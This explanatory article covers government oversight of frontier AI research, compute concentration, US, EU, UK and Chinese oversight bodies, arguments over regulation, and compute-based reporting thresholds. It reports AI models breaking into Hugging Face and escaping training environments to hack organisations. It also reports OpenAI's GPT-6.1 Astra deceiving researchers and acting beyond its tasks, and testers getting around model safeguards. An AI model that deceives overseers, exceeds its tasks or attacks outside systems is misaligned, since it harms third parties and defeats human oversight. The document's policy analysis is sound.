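# Government oversight of frontier AI research and the role of intelligence agencies

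## Who builds frontier AI and which public bodies watch it

Governments oversee frontier AI research to learn what the most capable AI systems can do and to act when they find a danger. A frontier model is an AI model whose general capabilities are at or near the highest of its time. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and governments depend on those companies for much of what they know. Britain has an institute that tests models by agreement with their developers, while the European Union and China work mainly through regulators. The United States has a civilian testing office, but in June 2026 it also gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

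### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and computer code, feed it to the network, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights when the network makes mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts.

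Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but does little to teach it how to use that knowledge. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good work in a particular field, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as code that runs. The review found that much of the recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question, whereas earlier progress came largely from making models bigger. This makes oversight harder, because a model's abilities may keep growing after pre-training, the stage that is easiest to notice.

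Developers also add safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests and using filters to block dangerous questions or answers. They may then release the model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

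### Why research is harder to watch than products

A company's staff may work with a model for weeks before its release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened Claude Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, described Mythos as the company's most capable model to date. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff had used Mythos widely during the later stages of development.

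The gap between what staff use and what the public can buy seems persistent. In a November 2026 blog post, *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a published chart of Anthropic's models to estimate that the gap averaged about five points on the company's in-house capability index between late February and late September. Anthropic adapted that index from a public one on which OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are eight points apart, though the two scales may not match exactly. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies also described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

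Companies have a commercial reason to accept this gap. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the Astra model had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He added that access to it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*).

Most rules on frontier AI are poorly suited to models used inside the companies that develop them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) attributes this to product law, which assumes that development ends before use begins, that the risk comes from outside users, and that a company's duties start when it enters the market. Once a model is released, users, researchers, journalists and competitors produce evidence about it whether or not its developer wants them to. An internal model gets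 no such scrutiny, and it may be riskier. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

Two events in 2026 show why a government might care about AI models before they are released. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers testing unreleased models at two companies also separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, as Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement. The sensitive part of the second event was a mathematical finding, which would remain even if the models were never released.

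Even outside evaluators invited in by a company see its internal evidence on the company's terms. The independent evaluator METR examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a real concern, but the redactions leave the public taking a good deal on trust.

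### Why a few firms hold the frontier

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, followed by Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their main Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of many of their models.

Computing power, or compute, sets the American five apart. The research group Epoch AI estimated how much each was using at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

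| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are too wide to show who was first. With a million such chips, a company could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. JUPITER, a publicly funded German supercomputer that was Europe's fastest when it opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That is around 4% of the smallest figure in the table, and scientists from many fields share the machine.

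The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a rich state or even a consortium of universities might be able to afford. Competing with the leading developers costs more, because they also spend heavily on experiments before the final training run and on serving users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and running its products, and it has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. No university can raise that much. A large government could, but it would have to compete for chips and researchers with firms that already pay for both with money from sales and investors.

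OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the AI chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google held around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the big cloud companies' capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027.

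Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers yet, although the share of OpenAI and Anthropic is growing, so others have hardware they could use to try to build frontier models. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Counting unreleased models would make the lead longer, but outsiders can only guess by how much. A government that watches only the few leading firms will see a dangerous ability early, but may then have months rather than years before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

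### Regulators, testing bodies and intelligence agencies

The public bodies that watch these companies have different powers. A regulator enforces binding rules and can demand information, order changes and impose penalties. A testing body measures what models can do, but it sees only what developers agree to show unless a law requires them to give it access. An intelligence agency gathers and analyses secret information for its own government and keeps most of its conclusions classified.

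**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** is the US government's civilian testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Under its founding announcement, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, it works through voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and voluntary standards, and has no power to compel anyone. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

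The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, does much of the world's most advanced code-breaking at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gives its director the job of deciding which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The order also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

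**The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)** oversees the American intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and advises the president. The DNI influences the agencies' priorities and budgets but has no regulatory authority over AI companies. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the DNI, the NSA's AI Security Center and other parts of government to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

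**The AI Security Institute (UK AISI)** is Britain's testing body and part of the government's science and technology department. Developers give it access by agreement. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI let it and CAISI examine non-public versions of their safety filters, and that the companies used the workarounds the testers found to strengthen their defences. The institute also houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the sustainable-development institute IISD.

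**The EU AI Office** is a regulator within the European Commission. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal from the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies must submit the most detailed document, a report on each model, when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that the main document for internal systems is a more general safety framework.

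**The Cyberspace Administration of China** is the country's internet regulator. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they cover research even less than the European rules do.

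The United States has no federal regulator for frontier models, although California and New York have passed their own laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a civilian agency would normally define a term like "covered frontier model" through public rulemaking, but the NSA's process will probably work as a classified intelligence function. The agency may already go further than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he names no sources and no models. If his account is right, companies face something close to a regulator without the usual published rules.

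### The United States, 2023 to 2026

- **30 October 2023.** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI.
- **20 January 2025.** President Donald Trump rescinds it on returning to office.
- **June 2025.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- **2 June 2026.** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government access to covered frontier models before their wider release.
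- **4 October 2026.** Trump names the DNI, Jay Clayton, to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", in an announcement that Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) covered.
- **December 2026.** News outlets report that the government asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption. The NSA disputes this, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

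## Whether to regulate large AI companies: the arguments

Federal oversight of frontier AI in the United States remains mostly voluntary, and people in the field have argued for years about whether it should stay that way. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) shaped much of the current case for mandatory oversight. Its 24 authors, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, pointed to three ways frontier models differ from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to get more out of a model. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly. In early 2023, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its announcement, violating the terms on which Meta had shared them with researchers.

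The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" called for safety standards, reports to a regulator and some means of enforcement, which might include licences to release or even develop a model. It considered licensing too burdensome for the models of the time, and reserved it for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker measures seemed unable to control.

Models have since come much closer to that description. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recalls Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Supporters of binding rules still have to show that such dangers justify a law. They make several arguments for this, and the usual objections weaken some more than others.

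### Harm to people outside the bargain

A developer and its customers choose to deal with each other because both expect to gain, but if criminals use the developer's model to attack a hospital, the patients are harmed without having had a choice. Because the developer doesn't bear the patients' losses, it will spend less on preventing them than the losses would justify, so the law should make it spend more. Economists call this kind of loss to outsiders an externality, and they reason the same way about factory smoke.

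AI models have already attacked organisations outside the companies that built them. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's models would attack it in July. In a statement titled *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, US congressman Gottheimer (2026) called for mandatory rules because OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations.

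It is less clear that the developer escapes the losses, since victims can sue. Liability law has an advantage over regulation because nobody has to foresee the harm. If courts made developers pay in full for the harm their models caused, this argument for new rules would fail. Courts might do so for fairly large harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, that counted damage of more than $500 million as a "critical harm". Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in June according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), could pay that many times over.

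Liability gives a company too little reason to take precautions when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $5 billion a year. A company worth $965 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is under $1 billion, and it would save money by refusing a $2 billion precaution that everyone else would want it to take. Victims must also prove which model harmed them and that its developer was careless, and much of the evidence would be on the developer's computers.

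Dean Ball has also proposed combining liability with private oversight. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, the government would license private bodies to supervise developers and periodically review those licences, but would leave the bodies largely free to decide how they work. Ball presents the scheme as transitional. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, shares Ball's preference for markets but sees limits to the scheme once AI becomes transformative or governments treat it as a security matter. The NSA's present role suggests that the US government has already begun to treat AI as a security matter.

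Liability defeats the externality argument for regulation when a victim can trace the harm to a company and the company can pay for it. The argument still applies to catastrophes, which are the harms that most worry supporters of frontier regulation.

### What the developer knows

A developer learns what a new model can do before anyone else does. Buyers cannot inspect the model, and the government knows mostly what the company chooses to share. People cannot guard against risks they don't know about, and a company with a product to sell has reasons to withhold bad news. The law should therefore make developers disclose what they know and let outsiders test their models.

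One weakness of this argument is that developers do not fully know what their models can do either. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company discovers some of a model's abilities only after a million people have used it. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and their report led the government to restrict the model for about two and a half weeks. A duty to disclose covers only what the company has found, so this argument supports independent testing at least as much as it supports reporting.

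Regulators' lack of knowledge can also be an argument against regulation, since it leaves them badly placed to write rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei traces this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek and pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. He says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. With a rigid list of requirements, items that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can revise its own list much more easily than a legislature can revise a law.

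Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that premature rules could lock in the wrong requirements and even burden safety research. They were right, and this is a decisive objection to most attempts to write detailed technical requirements into a statute. It is a much weaker objection to requiring companies to report to a regulator and submit to tests, because the reports and tests would give the regulator the knowledge it lacks.

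A regulator that depends on companies for its knowledge may also adopt their views, which political scientists call capture. Anderljung and colleagues suggested hiring independent experts, rotating staff between posts and making former officials wait before they work for companies they oversaw. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare, a legal publication, would instead give the industry a formal role. A self-regulatory organisation would write legally binding rules for every frontier developer, under the supervision of a government agency. Companies could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. According to the article, the executive branch is considering such a body.

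The usual model for an industry-run regulator is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers it as an example of a framework that keeps pace with its industry and draws on the industry's knowledge. Cato also accepts that frontier risks are real and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them. An industry body would have the expertise because its experts came from the companies, but one might distrust it for the same reason. The risk of capture, which also applies to the agencies that test models, is a good reason to give overseers their own staff and tests. It is a weak objection to having rules at all, because without a regulator the companies are in charge from the start.

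### When slowing down costs a company its lead

Suppose a developer thinks its next model needs three more months of safety work. If it waits and its rivals do not, it loses customers, staff and investors to them. Every developer knows this, so all of them go faster than they think wise. Only a rule that binds them all can change that, so the government should make one.

Employees of frontier developers have said much the same. *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, their July statement, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

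Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one company, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company keeps racing | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with a payoff of 2, although both would prefer 3. A law could get them both to 3 by penalizing racing.

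But the numbers may be wrong. If a company would rather slow down together than win alone, the 3 and the 4 should be swapped. Each company would then slow down if it could be sure that the other was doing so, and it would most need a way to check. Government might only need to allow the companies to talk and to verify each other's claims. Much of the disagreement about the race is about which of these two games the companies are playing. Two events of September 2026 offer some evidence.

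#### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and had acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

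No law required OpenAI to give up this release, and its decision refutes the strongest version of the race argument, in which no company can ever hold a product back. The decision is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it seems, though. OpenAI had plenty to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An agent that lies to its users and strays from its task is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold it. A harder test would be whether a company would withhold a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people. Giving up a release is also different from slowing research.

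OpenAI also set the standard itself, and a company can change its own standard. According to the page *Competition* on Frontier Voices, a weak source because the website is unsigned, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety commitment.

#### Subscribers sue over an alleged slowdown

On 12 September Amodei published an essay that urged the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day, all within nine hours according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their agreement fits the more hopeful game, although endorsing an idea is easy. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thought the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

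Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) sets out their case. The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less and breaks antitrust law. They trace the agreement to the employees' statement in July. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

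These are allegations, and four executives can publicly support the same idea without having made a deal. But the suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter developers from testing models jointly or sharing safety information, even when the public would clearly benefit. In his essay, Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

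The suit strengthens the case for government action. A company that slows down alone loses business, and companies that slow down together may have to defend themselves in court. A statute would remove both problems, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement. If the companies really would prefer to slow down together, a waiver and a means of verification might be enough.

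#### Rivals abroad

American law does not bind Chinese developers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote in August that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but few of those industries are in a race that governments believe will decide military power.

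How much this objection matters depends on what a rule delays. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a 30-day review before release would use up about a quarter of the lead in the market. It would use up little or none of the lead in research, since the developer could keep using the model in-house while officials tested it. A limit on the speed of research would reduce that lead directly, and the objection is decisive against such a limit if one country adopts it and its rivals do not. That is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort. Security rules, by contrast, protect the lead by making it harder for a foreign state to steal a model.

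### Power that no voter granted

Frontier developers decide which abilities reach the public, who gets them first and which requests a model refuses. If AI becomes as important as they expect, those decisions will shape people's work and safety as much as many laws do. Voters did not choose the people making these decisions and cannot remove them. Democracies put that kind of power under law, so they should regulate these companies too.

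Amodei accepts much of this. He compares the danger to the East India Company, a private firm that took on many features of a state, and doubts that either companies or governments can be fully trusted with AI.

The main difficulty is that regulation gives power to officials, who can misuse it too. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese-language report on a White House meeting with AI companies in August, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators asked the administration how it judges models and complained of ad hoc instructions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the reporter that a company cannot realistically refuse a nominally voluntary request once the White House sees a national security risk. Concern about unaccountable power applies to officials as well, so it does not justify giving them wide discretion. It better supports published rules, which limit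 both officials and companies.

Rules could also entrench the companies they are meant to restrain, because a large firm can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, charges that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Anthropic does have a commercial motive, but its fears could still be right. A compliance department that cost $100 million a year would equal 0.2% of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026, so the cost of chips is a far greater barrier to new frontier companies than the cost of compliance.

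The objection would defeat the argument if the rules applied to small developers, but legislators can prevent that by setting a high threshold. The objection still partly applies to open-weight models. OpenAI could easily follow a rule requiring developers to withdraw a dangerous model, but a company that had already published the model's weights could not.

### Company, model or use

Legislators who want binding rules must also decide what triggers them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare three targets, and the table's examples come from their paper.

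| Target | Example | What triggers the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training and, after an amendment, over $100 million in computing costs |
| Use | HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025 | An AI system's decision with a "material impact" on access to services or jobs |
| Company | Sample text by Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion a year spent on developing advanced general AI |

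Anderljung and colleagues suggested training compute as a first way to identify the models that needed attention. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* lists three advantages: compute tracks capability within a given type of model, regulators can measure it, and a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers.

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of an early rule that would have targeted the wrong thing. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Caputo (2025) concludes that rules based on the scale of pre-training become less effective as developers find other ways to improve models.

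Compute is also hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing used to produce artificial training data, or to run the part of a training run that crashed and had to be restarted. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of its use might count as training. These questions can be answered, but each state could answer them differently, and companies would have reason to stay just under the regulatory threshold.

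A law could use dangerous abilities directly as the trigger for regulation. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI maintain an up-to-date definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a perverse incentive in such triggers, since a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous abilities. Executive Order 14409 partly avoids this problem because the NSA's director makes the finding rather than the company, but this works only if the agency has access to the model.

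Rules on use leave developers free to experiment and put the duties where harm occurs. They suit cases such as a bank using AI to decide on loans. They can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under the Texas bill, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also miss risks that arise in training. A customer has little chance of noticing that a model deceives people, and may be deceived too.

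Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies rather than individual models. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A drug does not change in that way after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Some of the worst risks have little to do with any particular model. A foreign state might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor models. Company-wide duties can cover these risks, as well as models that a company never releases. Companies also change more slowly than models, so legislators would need to update the law less often.

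A spending trigger also has gaps. It would miss a developer who reached the frontier cheaply, and a foreign company that published its weights would be hard to regulate in any case. Companies can avoid the trigger by moving spending between categories and affiliated firms, much as they can avoid a model-based threshold by shrinking a training run. But only a handful of companies spend close to $1 billion a year, and outsiders can estimate their spending more easily than the abilities of an unreleased model. For research inside large companies, the company is the best of the three targets. Use-based rules still make sense for ordinary harms such as unfair loan decisions, and model tests can be one of a regulated company's duties. State and EU laws already combine these targets in different ways.

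### What the companies want

**OpenAI** wants Congress to set one national safety standard that replaces state laws. Gao reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wants to first persuade California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws, then have Congress adopt the result. Lehane says differing state laws take resources away from safety work. A single standard would also be cheaper for a company that sells everywhere, and it would stop any one state from setting stricter rules. Since the existing state laws mostly require disclosure, a national version would not change OpenAI's business much.

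**Anthropic** asks for more. Amodei's June essay proposes oversight modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only on those grounds and with protections against political favouritism. In December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described further proposals, including a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees. Gao adds that Anthropic opposes a federal law that overrides state laws unless it is at least as strong as the laws it replaces.

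Anthropic already submits its models to government testers, so compulsory testing would burden it less than a rival that does not. The company had just filed to go public when it suggested in June that a slowdown might benefit the world, and Bloomberg notes that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. That month the government restricted Anthropic's newest models by an order that took effect immediately, so it is easy to understand why the company wants clear rules that apply equally to every developer. Willison records Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. All of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections apply to its reliance on a compute threshold.

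**Google**'s president of global affairs, Kent Walker, has proposed a two-part plan, according to Gao. An independent body, with industry support and federal supervision, would verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. Lawmakers would update existing laws to deal with child safety, copyright and the effects on jobs. The plan resembles the self-regulatory body proposed in Lawfare, except that a company could decline the audit. Google would therefore control how much outsiders see, and would avoid a new general regulator for its dozens of AI products.

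**Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia** oppose early restrictions on open-weight models themselves, and have said so through a coalition that favours such models. They say that open models widen competition and help defenders find security flaws, and that restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposes a slowdown. "Run as fast as you can," he said in September, according to a Guardian report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both earn more when more people build AI. Meta has released open-weight models and would face new costs if the law treated publishing them as a hazard.

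The coalition's point about competition is fair, and it is the best answer to the fear of a few unaccountable firms. But it does not address the rapid spread of dangerous abilities, which worried Anderljung and colleagues in 2023. In August the White House sided with the coalition for the time being. Gao reports that Trump's advisers told the companies they would not extend the voluntary tests to open-weight models, so pre-release review will not cover the one kind of model that a developer cannot withdraw.

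## Making companies report what they are building

The United States had a national reporting rule for frontier models for almost fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 created it under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department, explain how it protected the weights from theft and share its safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed turning this into a quarterly questionnaire, but President Trump rescinded the order before the proposal was final.

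No comparable federal duty has replaced the one in Biden's order, which covered models still in training. Frontier developers now report to California, will soon report to New York and Illinois, and answer to regulators in the European Union and China if they offer their models there. The state laws mostly cover models at release and accidents that have already hurt people, so they leave out most of what went wrong in 2026.

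### Whom to cover

The American laws all start from training compute, because a company can estimate it before training begins. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a network reads, it does about two operations per weight in use, and correcting the weights takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens, where the active parameters are the weights in use. A model with a trillion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs

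6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is just over the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and twelve times the European one of 10²⁵. The total depends on the number of active parameters, and many recent models use only part of the network for each token. If this one used a tenth of its trillion parameters, training would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still above the European threshold but far below the American one.

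Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold reduction each year. If the reduction were exactly threefold, a developer could match the example model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two and 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three.

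| Law | Main trigger | Model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | Equally able model three years later (4.4 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, rescinded | 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Not covered |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act's rules on "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Covered | Covered only if designated |
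| China's 2023 rules | A public service that could influence opinion | Covered if offered to the public | Covered if offered to the public |

A year later, a new model as capable as the example would fall outside the American laws. The leading companies would still be covered, since they tend to use efficiency gains to make their models more capable, but the companies behind them would drop out, including those that publish their models' weights. If an ability is dangerous in itself, a fixed threshold stops covering models that have it just as more companies become able to build them. California's law counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving work out of pre-training, but this doesn't address efficiency gains. The state's technology department can advise legislators to redefine the law's scope, according to a California Assembly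 analysis of the bill.

New York at first combined the compute threshold with a $100 million threshold for training costs, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopted California's coverage rules instead. Under those rules, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has the full set of duties. A smaller company that passes the compute threshold must still report incidents and publish some information about each model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. Revenue is a poor measure of which companies are doing dangerous research, though it is a fair measure of which can afford to comply. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had no product to sell when it raised billions of dollars from investors.

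A capability threshold would not weaken as training became cheaper. The EU partly has one, because the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its abilities or reach justify it. The NSA's classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 is another. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses a capability threshold, so compute is the better trigger for a first report and capability for any heavier duties that might follow.

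### What they must report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to the Assembly's analysis, the law sets no particular standard for what the framework contains, so companies may choose their own precautions. They must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it.

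The law also covers models that only employees use. A large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The developer must do this every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies.

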